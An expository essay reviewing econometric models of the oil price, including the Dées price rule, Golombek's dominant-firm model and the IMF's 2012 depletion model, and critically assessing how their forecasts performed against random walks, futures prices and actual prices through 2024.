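All four b coefficients should be positive, so the signs in the equation show the expected direction of each effect. *Decomposition of Oil Price Changes* (Köstem, 2009) sets out how to measure the variables.

| Variable | Measure | Expected effect on price | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of stocks | OECD commercial stocks ÷ daily OECD demand | Lower | Refiners with full tanks can wait before buying |
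| Quota | OPEC's production limit, in million barrels a day | Lower | A higher limit allows more supply |
| Overproduction | OPEC output minus quota | Lower | Cheating adds oil beyond what OPEC planned |
| Capacity utilisation | OPEC output ÷ OPEC capacity | Higher | Less spare capacity remains to cover a disruption |

Stocks are measured in days because a given quantity of oil lasts less time when demand is higher. The measure excludes government reserves, which Köstem thought did not normally respond to market conditions. But stocks and prices don't always move in opposite directions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, companies built up stocks in case supply was interrupted, and this extra demand raised the price. An equation in which high stocks always lower the price will therefore mispredict it when companies are hoarding.

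Kaufmann and colleagues also concluded that private companies may hold less oil than would be best for importing countries as a whole. A company that stores more oil pays for the storage itself, but the lower price that results benefits every buyer.

The quota and overproduction add up to OPEC's output, so under this rule a change in the quota with output unchanged affects the price only if b₂ and b₃ differ. Suppose that an extra million barrels a day of quota lowers the price by $2, and the same amount of overproduction lowers it by $1.50. If OPEC raises its quota by a million barrels a day without pumping more oil, overproduction falls by a million. The higher quota lowers the price by $2 and the drop in overproduction raises it by $1.50, so the price falls by 50 cents.

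When OPEC pumps more oil from the same capacity, utilisation rises. The extra supply lowers the price through the quota or overproduction term, and later through stocks, but the loss of spare capacity raises it. The form of the equation doesn't determine which effect is larger. Kaufmann and others later changed the definition of utilisation to try to separate the effects of cheating.

### Does the price influence OPEC?

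A price rule with OPEC's decisions on the right-hand side works best if those decisions don't depend on the price. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this with Granger causality tests. One variable Granger-causes another if its past values help predict the other, beyond what the other's own past values predict. In their data, utilisation, quotas, overproduction and OECD stocks Granger-caused the real oil price, but the price did not Granger-cause any of them.

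They concluded that OPEC does influence the price and argued that this undermines regressions like Griffin's, which treat the price as a cause of OPEC's output. Several later studies that Köstem reviews agree that stocks affect the price and not the other way round.

Granger causality only shows which variable moves first. If traders buy oil because they expect OPEC to cut its quotas next month, the price rises before the cut that caused it. The result is also hard to reconcile with OPEC's record. OPEC cut its quotas in 1999 after the price had dropped to about $11, its lowest level since 1973, and the cut looks very much like a response to the price. OPEC had few other occasions to respond this way, since the real price stayed between roughly $15 and $25 for most of 1986 to 1998.

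Studies of later years found that the price does influence OPEC. King, Deng and Metz (2011), in *An Econometric Analysis of Oil Price Movements*, studied monthly prices, quotas and deviations from quota during the 2000s. When the three departed from their long-run relationship, both the price and the deviations adjusted, and a higher price tended to bring higher quotas. The draft was preliminary, but *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (2018), from the Riyadh research centre KAPSARC, gives similar results for 2000 to 2016. OPEC's quarterly quotas rose with the oil price and with current and expected demand, and fell when stocks or spare capacity were high.

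A scenario with fast demand growth and unchanged quotas therefore leaves out an increase that OPEC would probably make. Kaufmann seems to have noticed this gap, because he ended his 2005 presentation with two questions for future Project LINK meetings: what determines OPEC's quotas, and what determines its capacity.

### Solving the equations for one quarter

The equations depend on each other within the quarter, because the price depends on utilisation and stocks, which depend on demand, which depends on the price. A computer can solve them by starting from a trial price, using the equations to calculate a new one, and repeating this until the price stops changing. The stocks left at the end of the quarter carry over to the next.

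Before any of this, the user has to supply several exogenous variables:

- economic growth in each region, and the inflation and exchange rates needed to calculate real oil prices
- OPEC's quotas and production capacity
- the geological curve for non-OPEC production, and any institutional changes such as a new tax or a war
- an assumption about whether OPEC will produce the call

Here is one quarter with invented numbers. World demand is 75 million barrels a day, of which the OECD uses 48 million. Non-OPEC producers supply 48 million, and OPEC supplies 27 million from a capacity of 30 million. Its quota is 25 million. OECD stocks would last 55 days, and oil costs $25 a barrel.

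If GDP then rises by 2% in every region, demand increases by 1%, to 75.75 million barrels a day, because the income elasticity is 0.5. Non-OPEC supply hasn't reacted yet, so the call on OPEC rises to 27.75 million. OPEC produces that amount, and utilisation rises from 90% to 92.5%. The same stocks now last 54.5 days.

Suppose the price rule takes $1 off the price for each extra day of stocks and for each extra million barrels a day of quota or overproduction, and adds 50 cents for each extra percentage point of utilisation. The fall in days of stocks then adds 54 cents. The rise of 0.75 million barrels a day in overproduction takes off 75 cents, and the rise in utilisation adds $1.25. The new price is $26.04.

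At $26.04, though, consumers buy slightly less (an elasticity of −0.05) and non-OPEC producers pump slightly more (an elasticity of 0.05). This reduces the call on OPEC, and the price rule then gives $25.76. Repeating the calculation gives $25.84, and the price then settles at $25.82.

| | Before | First pass | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| World demand (million barrels a day) | 75.00 | 75.75 | 75.63 |
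| Non-OPEC supply (million barrels a day) | 48.00 | 48.00 | 48.08 |
| Call on OPEC (million barrels a day) | 27.00 | 27.75 | 27.55 |
| OPEC utilisation | 90.0% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Days of OECD stocks | 55.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Price | $25.00 | $26.04 | $25.82 |

For simplicity, this example leaves out the gradual error correction and lets the price move to its long-run level at once.

The result depends heavily on OPEC's behaviour. If OPEC had kept its output at 27 million barrels a day, the shortage would have been met from stocks. Assuming it was met entirely from the OECD's commercial stocks, the price would have reached $26.24 in the first quarter and $26.77 in the second. It would have kept rising as stocks fell until, at about $28, demand and non-OPEC supply had adjusted enough to close the gap.

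The effect of a quota increase also depends on where the oil goes. Suppose the price is again $25 and OPEC raises both its quota and its output by 1 million barrels a day. The higher quota lowers the price by $1, but higher utilisation raises it by $1.67. If the extra oil goes into OECD tanks, it adds nearly two days of stocks over the quarter, and the price falls by $1.23 in total before anyone else responds. If the oil is stored outside the OECD, say in China, the price rises by 67 cents under the rule. More accurate coefficients might avoid this odd result, but the rule would still omit oil stored outside the OECD.

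### Deriving the price from OPEC's profits

Golombek and colleagues also estimated a quarterly model, using data for 1986 to 2009, but replaced the price rule with the assumption that OPEC maximizes its profit. As in Salant's model, OPEC is a dominant firm and the other producers take the price as given. OPEC sets the price knowing that a higher one reduces demand and increases the other producers' output, which leaves it with fewer sales.

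The model has three equations, for world demand, non-OPEC supply and OPEC's price. The long-run elasticities are −0.34 for demand with respect to price, 1.11 for demand with respect to income, and 0.31 for non-OPEC supply. OPEC's price is its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more barrel, multiplied by a markup. The markup depends on the elasticity of demand for OPEC's own oil:

elasticity for OPEC = [demand elasticity − (1 − OPEC's share) × non-OPEC supply elasticity] ÷ OPEC's share

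markup = 1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ elasticity for OPEC)

OPEC had about 40% of the market for most of the period. The first formula gives (−0.34 − 0.6 × 0.31) ÷ 0.4, or −1.32, so OPEC would lose 1.32% of its sales for each 1% increase in the price. The markup, which is the ratio of the price to OPEC's marginal cost, is then about 4.2.

The markup is very sensitive to OPEC's share of the market, rising from 2.8 at a 35% share to 8.4 at 45%. At around 50% the formula no longer gives a valid markup, because demand for OPEC's oil responds so weakly to price that OPEC could always earn more by raising it. The same thing happens with short-run elasticities. If they are −0.05 for demand and 0.05 for supply, a group with 40% of the market has no profit-maximizing price. The theory therefore needs long-run elasticities, so even though its data are quarterly, the model is poorly suited to predicting the next quarter's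 price.

The main advantage of Golombek and colleagues' model is how they estimated it. Price and quantity affect each other, so a simple regression of one on the other may mix up the demand curve with the supply curve. They criticise earlier work, including Kaufmann's, for not dealing with this, and use instrumental variables to address it. A change in drilling costs, for example, shifts supply but gives motorists no direct reason to drive less, so one can estimate the slope of the demand curve from how consumption responds.

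The assumption about OPEC also changes the estimates. When Golombek and colleagues treated OPEC as another competitive producer, the estimated price elasticity of demand was slightly positive and statistically insignificant, and the income elasticity fell to about 0.5. A formal comparison favoured the dominant-firm version.

Hansen and Lindholt had found less support for a similar theory using earlier data. They found that OPEC had clearly affected the price but had not behaved as a pure profit-maximising dominant producer. The theory fitted only a smaller group, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, and only to some extent, from 1994 onwards. The Dées price rule avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on why OPEC sets a particular quota.

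The Golombek model doesn't use quotas, spare capacity or stocks to set the price, so it can't show what would happen if OPEC raised its quota next month. The user supplies world GDP and production costs, and the model calculates OPEC's output from them. That makes it better suited to explaining long-run trends. Golombek and colleagues used it to calculate how the price would have moved if GDP or costs had followed a different path. They found that world GDP accounted for most of the price increase over the period they studied, and that rising production costs also contributed after 2004.

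## Testing the Dées model, and the price rise of 2004 to 2006

Dées and colleagues offered their model as a way to analyse "oil market developments and risks". They ran it over past years to see whether it reproduced the actual oil price. They also changed its inputs, such as OPEC's quotas, and recorded how the price responded.

### Reproducing the late 1990s

Longo and colleagues report that the historical test covers 1995 to 2000 and that the price equation gave accurate in-sample forecasts, both static and dynamic. Those years were hard to reproduce because the price fell during Asia's economic slump in 1997 and 1998, then rebounded sharply when OPEC cut its quotas in 1999. But Ghalayini, who modelled the oil price using world GDP, was less impressed with this family of models and pointed to significant errors in certain periods.

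A static forecast starts each quarter from the actual price in the quarter before. A dynamic forecast uses an actual price only at the start, then builds each quarter's forecast on the previous forecast. Suppose oil costs $30 and rises by $4 every quarter, while an equation always predicts a rise of $1. After a year the price is $46. The static forecast for that quarter is $43, which is $1 more than the previous quarter's actual price of $42, and the dynamic forecast is $34, which is the original $30 plus four predicted rises of $1.

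An accurate dynamic run over six years is therefore some evidence for the model, although the pull towards the long-run level limits how far the forecasts can drift. In a historical test, the modeller calculates that level from actual stocks, quotas and output.

Tracking history is a weaker test than forecasting because the modeller already knows what OPEC did. To reproduce the price rebound of 1999, the modeller enters OPEC's actual quota cuts, and the equation calculates a higher price from them. A forecaster using the same equation in late 1998 would have had to guess that OPEC was about to cut quotas, and by how much.

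The coefficients also gave the model an advantage, because they were estimated on data from 1984 to 2002, which includes every quarter of the test. An equation fitted to the collapse of 1998 should do better on 1998 than one estimated on data up to 1997.

### Changing one input at a time

For a simulation, the modeller runs the model with baseline inputs, then changes one input and runs it again. The difference between the two price paths is the estimated effect. Demand and non-OPEC supply responded weakly to price, but Dées and colleagues found that OPEC's decisions on quotas and capacity utilisation had a large and immediate effect on the price.

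Because those responses are weak, nearly all the additional oil has to come from OPEC or storage when economic activity speeds up, and the price rises. The worked example of a 2% increase in GDP shows this.

The immediate effect of OPEC's decisions is partly built into the model, because quotas and utilisation are terms in the price rule. The modellers chose those terms, and the data determine how large their effect is. Forecasting with the model is awkward because the user has to guess OPEC's quotas and capacity, which are among the inputs with the strongest effect on the price. Someone who only wants to know what a particular quota cut would do doesn't have this problem, because the cut is given.

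### Three additions to the price rule

WTI passed $60 a barrel in August 2005 and reached a record $77 a year later. In *Assessing the factors behind oil price changes*, a European Central Bank working paper, Dées, Gasteuil and colleagues (2008) added refinery utilisation, a non-linear effect of OPEC's capacity utilisation, and futures market conditions to the price equation to see what had caused the rise. The same four economists published a journal version as *Oil prices* (Kaufmann, Dées and colleagues, 2008).

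Schoener (2010), in *Dynamics of the Oil Price*, an unfinished master's thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, sets out the equation with its 2008 coefficients. Leaving out the constant, it is:

real price = −2.06 × days of stocks + OPEC capacity effect − 2.09 × refinery utilisation + 3.25 × futures spread

In the equation, the price of crude falls by $2.09 when American refineries use one more percentage point of their capacity. Many analysts thought the opposite, that a shortage of refining capacity had helped to push up the price.

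Kaufmann and colleagues explained this by the mix of crude that refineries buy. Light crude is cheaper to process and yields more petrol, so refiners use it first. When they need to produce more, they turn to heavy crude, which sells at a discount, and the discount widens. If refiners buy 80 barrels of light crude at $60 and 20 of heavy at $50, the average price is $58. If they then increase their purchases of heavy crude to 30 barrels and its price falls to $47, the average falls to $56.45, although light crude still costs $60.

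This explanation works only for an average price. Schoener therefore re-estimated the equation with the price of WTI, a single light crude whose price can't fall merely because refiners change their mix of crudes. The coefficient on refinery utilisation was still negative, and about three times as large.

Schoener suggested that the effect might run the other way. In annual data, petrol prices rose by only 0.71 for each unit increase in WTI, so expensive crude reduced refiners' margins, which might lead them to process less. But Schoener found no significant link between margins and refinery utilisation, so this argument also lacks evidence for one of its steps. A few unusual episodes may have influenced the estimate. US utilisation reached 99.9% in 1998, when oil was very cheap, and hurricanes Katrina and Rita cut it abruptly in 2005, when oil was expensive.

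Anyone using the equation for scenarios needs to know whether refinery utilisation moves the price of crude or the reverse. Taken at face value, the coefficient means that a five-point drop in utilisation adds about $10 to the price. If the price moves utilisation, shutting refineries would not have that effect.

In the original price rule, an extra percentage point of OPEC capacity utilisation had the same effect on price at 80% as at 97%. That is hard to believe, because at 97% OPEC has almost no spare capacity left to cover a disruption. In the EIA's rule from the 1980s, the price response became steeper near full capacity. According to Longo and colleagues' data, OPEC's spare capacity averaged 2 million barrels a day between 1993 and 2005, and at its lowest was about half a million.

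The extended equation uses the utilisation measure, its square and its cube, so that the effect on the price can change direction twice. Schoener reasons that producers have a normal operating range. Below it, they struggle to cover their fixed costs, and above it they have to put off maintenance. The price should therefore react strongly outside the range and mildly inside it.

The measure itself is an odd one, at least as Schoener describes it:

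capacity measure = utilisation × OPEC's share of world output ÷ cheating rate

The cheating rate is OPEC's production above quota divided by OECD oil demand. Cheating raises utilisation but also adds oil to the market, so the idea is to count it differently from other increases in utilisation.

In the invented quarter used earlier for the price rule, OPEC produces 27 million barrels a day from a capacity of 30 million, with a quota of 25 million. World output is 75 million and OECD demand is 48 million. The measure is 0.9 × 0.36 ÷ 0.042, or about 7.8. If OPEC loses 2 million barrels a day of capacity, leaving 1 million to spare, the measure rises to 8.3 and the price rises by about 55 cents under the 2008 coefficients. If OPEC instead raises its quota by 1 million without pumping more oil, the measure doubles and the price rises by $3.39.

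So a change on paper has six times the effect of losing two-thirds of all spare capacity. The measure seems to reflect how closely OPEC keeps to its quotas more than how much spare capacity it has. With these coefficients, the price starts to climb steeply again only when the measure passes 71. In the invented quarter, that would require overproduction of about 0.2 million barrels a day, but in Longo and colleagues' quarterly data for 1993 to 2005, overproduction never fell below 0.63 million.

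The idea of a non-linear price response has better support than this particular formula. Michael Ye, John Zyren and Joanne Shore, whose work Longo and colleagues review, gave unusually low and unusually high oil stocks separate effects on the price, and their model forecast prices better than a linear version did. Burian and Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Non-linearities in oil prices*, found that the risk of a large price rise is greatest when supply is tight and investors have already bet heavily on higher prices.

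The last addition is the futures spread, which is the price of a four-month contract minus that of the nearest one. Each one-dollar increase in the spread is associated with a spot price $3.25 higher. A plausible reason is that a higher price for later delivery encourages traders to buy oil now and store it. Schoener attributes the positive relationship to fears of shortages, but a shortage normally makes oil for immediate delivery more expensive than oil for later delivery, which would make the spread negative.

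Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that the variables together accounted for much of a $27 rise in the oil price between 2004 and 2006. By the 2008 coefficients, a $27 rise from any one variable alone would require a large change: a loss of 13 days of stocks, a 13-point drop in refinery utilisation or an $8.30 increase in the futures spread.

### Forecasting one quarter at a time

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the extended equation out of sample and found that its one-step-ahead forecasts were about as accurate as those implied by far-month futures contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange. This is better evidence than the earlier historical run, because the test quarters were not used to estimate the equation.

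But in a one-step-ahead test, the forecaster learns the actual price after every quarter and starts again from there, so an equation that underestimates a long rise never falls far behind it. Longo and colleagues' figures for a random walk show how much this helps. Their version adds the average past increase, about 22 cents a quarter, to the latest price, so it is almost a no-change forecast. In 2004 and 2005 its typical error, measured as the square root of the MSPE, was $4.86 when it restarted from the actual price each quarter and $19 when it had to forecast the whole period from the end of 2003. A random walk doesn't explain the price rise, yet it appears to follow it quite well in the one-quarter test.

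The timing of the other variables also matters. Anyone could have used the equation at the time if it needs only last quarter's stocks, refinery runs and futures spread. But if it needs their values for the quarter being forecast, it has the same weakness as the historical run, especially for the futures spread, which traders set at the same time as the spot price.

Matching the futures market is also not a very high standard. In one of the studies that Longo and colleagues review, Chernenko and co-authors found that futures and a random walk performed very similarly from 1989 to 2003. The equation may well have had some predictive value, but a tie with futures over a couple of years isn't evidence that it would have beaten a forecast of no change.

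### Structural equations against equations with futures prices

Longo and colleagues ran a broader comparison over nearly the same period. Their "structural" equations use oil demand, stocks and, in some versions, OPEC's output. The "financial" equations use futures prices, and the "mixed" equations use both kinds of variable. They estimated the quarterly structural and mixed equations on data from 1993 to 2003 and tested them on 2004 and 2005.

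The table shows their static forecasts one quarter ahead. The last column compares each equation's MSPE with that of the random walk.

| Equation | Average error | Typical error | MSPE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: futures price, demand, stocks | 2.7% | $1.47 | 0.09 |
| Financial: four-month futures price | 2.8% | $1.71 | 0.12 |
| Random walk | 8.3% | $4.86 | 1.0 |
| Structural: demand, stocks, last quarter's price | 16.2% | $9.97 | 4.2 |
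| Structural: demand, stocks, OPEC output | 27.6% | $16.88 | 12.0 |
| Structural: demand, stocks, OPEC output, last quarter's price | 30.6% | $17.93 | 13.6 |

Nobody could have used the mixed and financial equations to forecast, although their results look excellent. They predict a quarter's spot price from the futures price in that same quarter, and the two prices move together almost perfectly. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that the futures price is as hard to predict as the spot price.

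They also tested a monthly equation that uses only earlier futures prices, which a forecaster would have had. One month ahead, its typical error was $4.00, compared with $3.50 for the random walk. The regression itself may have made the forecasts less accurate, because its estimated coefficients pull high prices down towards the level of earlier years even when the market is rising. Given a futures price of $50, for example, it predicts a spot price of $48.79.

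The structural equations did much worse than the random walk, even though they too used actual demand for the quarter being forecast. The two equations with OPEC's output had fitted the past well, explaining 93% and 94% of the variation in the price up to 2003, after an adjustment for the number of variables. The equation without OPEC's output explained only 84%, but its forecasts were much better.

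Part of the good fit came from dummy variables. Both equations that include OPEC's output have one for 1999 onwards, to represent a change in OPEC's behaviour. In one of these equations, it adds $8.30 to the price in every quarter from then on. This helps the equation match the higher prices of 1999 to 2003, but it does not help predict that prices would double again.

The most accurate structural equation also had the largest coefficient on last quarter's price, 0.66. The least accurate had a coefficient of 0.24, so its forecasts kept returning to the price that demand and stocks would have implied in the 1990s. Prices in these equations probably respond so little to demand because OPEC could often meet extra demand from spare capacity in that decade. In the most accurate equation, a 1% increase in demand raises the price by about 1% at once and by 2.9% eventually, if stocks don't change.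 With no spare capacity and the elasticities of 0.05 discussed earlier, the price would rise by nearer 10%.

The structural equations looked better over longer horizons. In dynamic forecasts from rolling samples, two of them had typical errors of $6.87 and $7.28, compared with $7.91 for the random walk. This is weak evidence, because each rolling sample has only eight quarterly observations for estimating at least five coefficients, and the random walk's results draw on a longer span of data. When Longo and colleagues used the full 1993–2003 sample, the structural equation with OPEC's output and last quarter's price had a typical dynamic error of $22.45, compared with $19 for the random walk.

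Longo and colleagues collected data on OPEC's quotas and capacity utilisation but left both out of the structural equations they tested, so none of these equations is the Dées price rule. Their results are therefore evidence against a wider class of equations that predict the price from demand, stocks and output. They still thought the complete Dées model could be used to forecast the variables that other price equations need.

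### The equation in 2008 and after

Oil prices rose further after 2006. By Schoener's figures, WTI peaked at about $140 in the summer of 2008 and fell to $44 two quarters later. Kaufmann (2011), in *The role of market fundamentals and speculation in recent price changes*, attributed the spike partly to supply and demand. Chinese oil demand kept growing while non-OPEC production, which had risen for a decade, suddenly stopped rising. OPEC had to raise output faster than it could add capacity, which used up its spare capacity.

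That much fits the framework of the Dées model. But Kaufmann, who had helped build the price rule, also argued that speculation had magnified the price changes. Part of his evidence was the "statistical and predictive failures" of an econometric price model based on market fundamentals.

The failure is evidence against relying on a fundamentals-based equation in 2007 and 2008, but only weak evidence of speculation, because an equation can also fail if it omits a physical variable or responds too mildly to tight capacity. Kaufmann's case for speculation also rested on an increase in private US crude stocks since 2004 and on repeated breakdowns, which began that year, in the normal relation between spot and far-month futures prices. If he is right about the breakdowns, far-month contracts were priced unusually in the years when the extended equation was tested against them.

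Schoener's estimates, which run to the end of 2008, give some idea of how unstable the equation was. The table shows the change in price that goes with a one-unit increase in each variable.

| Variable | 2008 coefficients | Schoener's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Days of stocks | −$2.06 | −$7.01 |
| US refinery utilisation (percentage points) | −$2.09 | −$6.68 |
| Futures spread (dollars) | +$3.25 | +$13.47 |

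All the signs are the same, but the effects are three or four times as large. Some of the difference must come from using WTI instead of an average crude price, and some from including a year when oil cost over $100. But a stable relationship between stocks and the price should not triple in strength when the sample grows by a few years.

The price's tendency to return to its long-run level had also weakened. Over the whole period, Schoener found no statistically significant tendency of this kind. A tendency appeared when Schoener dropped the last eight quarters, or added dummy variables for the seasons and the financial crisis. With the dummies, an estimated 24% of the gap between the price and its long-run level closed each quarter, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

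Other work suggests that other oil price equations also have unstable coefficients. *Determinants of Crude Oil Prices* (2009), published by the Austrian central bank, tested about thirty possible influences on the oil price, including supply, demand, OPEC and speculation. It used Bayesian model averaging, which estimates many combinations of variables and gives more weight to those the data support. The importance of individual factors changed over time, and none dominated throughout.

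### Long projections and the analysis of risks

Fattouh (2007), in *The drivers of oil prices*, compared three ways of analysing the oil price: models based on the theory of exhaustible resources, supply-and-demand frameworks, and an informal approach that studies particular episodes in their historical context. The Dées model is a supply-and-demand framework. Fattouh thought these methods had major limitations, above all for long-term projections.

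A small error in forecast demand growth becomes large over a long projection. The world consumed about 83 million barrels of oil a day in 2005, and OPEC produced about 34 million. If a forecaster expects demand to grow by 2% a year and it grows by 1.5%, the error after one quarter is about 0.1 million barrels a day. After twenty years it is 11.6 million, a third of OPEC's 2005 output. The forecast call on OPEC is off by the whole error unless prices or other producers adjust. The forecaster also has to assume twenty years of OPEC quotas and investment, and OPEC's policy may change in that time.

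One can reply that Dées and colleagues built their model to analyse developments and risks, not to predict the price in 2025. A central bank might want to know how much oil prices would rise if OPEC lost a million barrels a day of capacity, even if it doesn't expect that loss. The bank can use a system of equations to estimate the effect and combine it with, say, slower economic growth. Both are hard to do with the informal approach, although it allows comparison with similar episodes in the past.

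This is a good answer to the complaint about long projections. It is less helpful when the coefficients themselves are in doubt, because a scenario depends on them as much as a forecast does. If a central bank wants to estimate how the loss of one day's stocks would affect the price, it gets about $2 from the 2008 coefficients and $7 from Schoener's.

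## The International Monetary Fund's models of oil depletion and technology

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built an annual model in *The Future of Oil* (Benes, Chauvet and colleagues, 2012) and used it to forecast the oil price ten years ahead, the kind of long projection that Fattouh distrusted. Other researchers at the time were using small vector autoregressions to forecast the next few months or years.

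Benes and colleagues began with forecasts that had been wrong in opposite directions. The EIA had assumed that producers would supply whatever the world demanded, and its 2001 forecast of output in 2010 was 8.7 million barrels a day too high. The geologist Colin Campbell expected old fields to run down quickly, and his 2003 forecast, for a narrower definition of oil, was 4.5 million barrels a day too low. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist, had fitted a Hubbert curve to world output and predicted a peak in late 2005, followed by a decline. Output stopped growing at about that time but didn't decline. Benes and colleagues thought that high prices had kept it up, so they included both geology and price in one equation.

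### Supply and demand in the 2012 model

The supply equation is:

annual output ÷ cumulative output = a − b × cumulative output + c × this year's price + d × average price four to six years ago

Without the two price terms, the equation is the Hubbert curve. The term in this year's price represents producers drawing on spare capacity. The term in older prices represents exploration and new technology, which take at least four years to yield oil.

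At oil prices from just before 2012, a 1% price rise increased output by about 0.15% immediately, but by only 0.02% through exploration and technology. This worried Benes and colleagues, because producers can't keep raising output from spare capacity once they have used it up.

With the estimated numbers filled in, the demand equation is:

growth in oil demand = −1.8% + 0.91 × GDP growth − 0.02 × this year's price growth − 0.06 × average annual price growth over the previous nine years

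A lasting 1% price rise therefore cuts demand by 0.02% in the first year and by 0.08% after ten years. Benes and colleagues also let both price effects grow to as much as 2.5 times these values when oil is very expensive.

In the IMF model, unlike the Dées model, the price is whatever makes supply equal demand. Supply and demand respond so weakly to price that a temporary 1% fall in output raises the price by more than 30%. The model also has equations for world GDP, so the forecaster doesn't have to provide figures for GDP growth. It leaves out OPEC's quotas and oil stocks, so it can't show the effect of a quota cut.

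### Adding prior judgement to 29 years of data

Benes and colleagues had annual data for 1983 to 2011, only 29 observations for more than fifteen coefficients. Ordinary estimation on so little data can easily give absurd results, such as demand that rises with the price, so they used Bayesian estimation. The economist first states a prior, a range of plausible values for each coefficient, usually taken from earlier studies. The data then shift that range, and the tighter the prior, the less they shift it.

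The prior for the 0.06 in the demand equation was centred on 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the data alone had pointed to 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the prior's standard deviation would have been one-fifth as large as the data's. Assuming normal distributions, the prior would then have received 25 times the weight, and the combined estimate would have been 0.0615, barely above the prior's centre.

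The estimate stayed at 0.06, and the immediate effect of price on demand moved only from a prior of 0.02 to 0.021, so both numbers seem to come almost entirely from earlier research. There was little earlier research on supply, so Benes and colleagues used very loose priors for the supply coefficients and estimated them mainly from the data.

The least-studied part of the model rested on 29 observations. In Econbrowser's *Peak oil and price incentives*, the economist James Hamilton thought the new equation was clearly better than Deffeyes's curve, but noted the old difficulty of separating supply effects from demand effects. He also cited work by John Boyce, who found that applying the same curve-fitting method to 21 farm crops predicts that the world will eventually stop growing all of them.

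### A test during a long price rise

The table shows the typical errors of the model's rolling forecasts for 2003 to 2011. The errors are presumably percentages, since the real price never moved by $100 within five years. The table compares the price forecasts with a random walk and the output forecasts with those published by the EIA.

| Years ahead | Price: model | Price: random walk | MSPE ratio for price | Output: model | Output: EIA |
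|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 27.7 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 47.4 | 0.14 | 1.97 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 57.9 | 0.12 | 2.31 | 3.51 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 79.0 | 0.08 | 2.41 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 100.0 | 0.06 | 2.69 | 5.72 |

Benes and colleagues called the price results "dramatic". Their MSPE ratio of 0.06 is far better than anything else in the literature on oil price forecasts, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

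The price rose in most of the years from 2001 to 2011, and the depletion term made the model predict a rise every time. Any forecast with a strong upward trend would have beaten a no-change forecast over those years. The table also contains fewer separate tests than it appears to, because only two five-year forecasts fit into ten years without overlapping.

The model also benefited from hindsight. Each rolling forecast used only data up to its starting date, but Benes and colleagues designed the equations after seeing the whole period, with information that a forecaster in 2003 did not have. They added the price to the supply equation because output after 2003 had been higher than Deffeyes's curve implied. Their priors drew on Deffeyes's 2005 book and an IMF study from 2011, and they based the demand response at high prices on the prices of 2008 and 2011.

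### The forecast for 2021

The central forecast was that the real price of oil would nearly double over the following decade. Hamilton put that price at about $180 a barrel by the end of the decade.

A rough calculation with the demand equation explains the doubling. At the model's long-run GDP growth rate of 4% a year, demand would grow by 0.91 × 4 − 1.8, or about 1.8% a year, if the price stayed constant. Output grows by only 0.9% a year in the model, so the price must rise enough to cut demand growth by the other 0.9 points. The price elasticities add up to 0.08, but Benes and colleagues made them about 1.75 times as large at 2011 prices, which gives 0.14. The price therefore has to rise by 0.9 ÷ 0.14, or 6.4% a year, which makes it 86% higher after ten years.

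In the model this does little harm to the world economy, because the oil price slows growth only when it rises by more than 7% a year. Benes and colleagues doubted this part of the model and suspected there was a "pain barrier" beyond which expensive oil would do much more damage.

The error bands were wide. For output, the 90% band ran from no growth to nearly the historical rate of 1.5% to 2% a year. For the price, even the lower edge of the band was above the very high levels of the time. In the one alternative scenario they charted, which was even more pessimistic, c (the immediate supply response) was about a fifth smaller, output grew by 0.5% a year and the price doubled.

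The next table shows what happened to oil prices, using annual data from FRED's *Global price of APSP crude oil*, an IMF average of Brent, Dubai and WTI. The inflation adjustment uses the consumer price index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Year-over-Year Inflation Rate*.

| Year | Price | In 2011 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $104 | $104 |
| 2014 | $96 | $92 |
| 2016 | $43 | $41 |
| 2018 | $69 | $61 |
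| 2020 | $42 | $36 |
| 2021 | $69 | $57 |
| 2022 | $96 | $74 |
| 2024 | $79 | $57 |

In 2021 the real price was only a little over half its 2011 level, far below the bottom of the 90% band. Outcomes should fall outside such a band one time in ten. The pandemic was not the only cause of the low price, since it had been nearly as low in 2018. Even in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price averaged only $74. A no-change forecast made in 2011 would have been $47 too high for 2021. The model's forecast was about $120 too high, so its squared error was nearly seven times as large.

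The bands were too narrow because they did not account for the possibility that the supply equation itself would stop being true. In slides from November 2012, Benes and colleagues explained that the bands combined the uncertainty from random shocks to the market with the uncertainty from imprecise estimates of the coefficients.

The output forecast was much more accurate. World production in 2021 was 90.1 million barrels a day, according to Energy Institute figures in Planète Énergies' *Global Oil Production*. That is 32.9 billion barrels a year, which is inside the band. The world therefore produced roughly the expected amount of oil at about a third of the expected price. Both equations must have been wrong, because at $57 the supply equation implies less oil than companies produced and the demand equation implies more than people bought.

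### Shale and the supply equation

The biggest change in supply was American shale oil, also called tight oil. Kilian (2015) explains in *How has shale oil affected the global oil price?* that companies extract it by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock, and that conventional wells could not have done so. Kilian gives shale as one reason the growing shortage that many observers had expected never arrived.

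American tight oil output rose from 0.8 million barrels a day in 2010 to 8.9 million in 2024, according to the EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48*. In the IMF's equation, doubling the oil price raises world output through exploration and technology by only about 1.4%, or a little over a million barrels a day. The data from 1983 to 2011 include almost no shale production, so no method of estimation could have found a larger response to price in them.

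A higher price elasticity would not necessarily have fixed the equation. *Much ado about nothing* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, used demand-driven price changes to trace the world supply curve and found it almost always close to vertical. If that is right, shale added a large amount of oil at any given price without making world supply much more responsive to price. The error was then in the number for depletion, which Benes and colleagues had treated as fixed.

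In *The Shale Revolution and the Dynamics of the Oil Market*, Balke, Jin and Yücel (2024) modelled shale as a fall in production costs and found that it lowers the oil price by 24% in the short run and by 48% once the transition is complete. In the 2020 working paper, Balke and colleagues estimated that without shale the 2018 price would have been about 36% higher, or $83 in 2011 dollars, which is still below the 2011 price. Even if the full 48% had applied in 2021, the price without shale would have been about $111, well short of $180. Shale explains much of the forecast error, but weaker demand must explain a good part of the rest.

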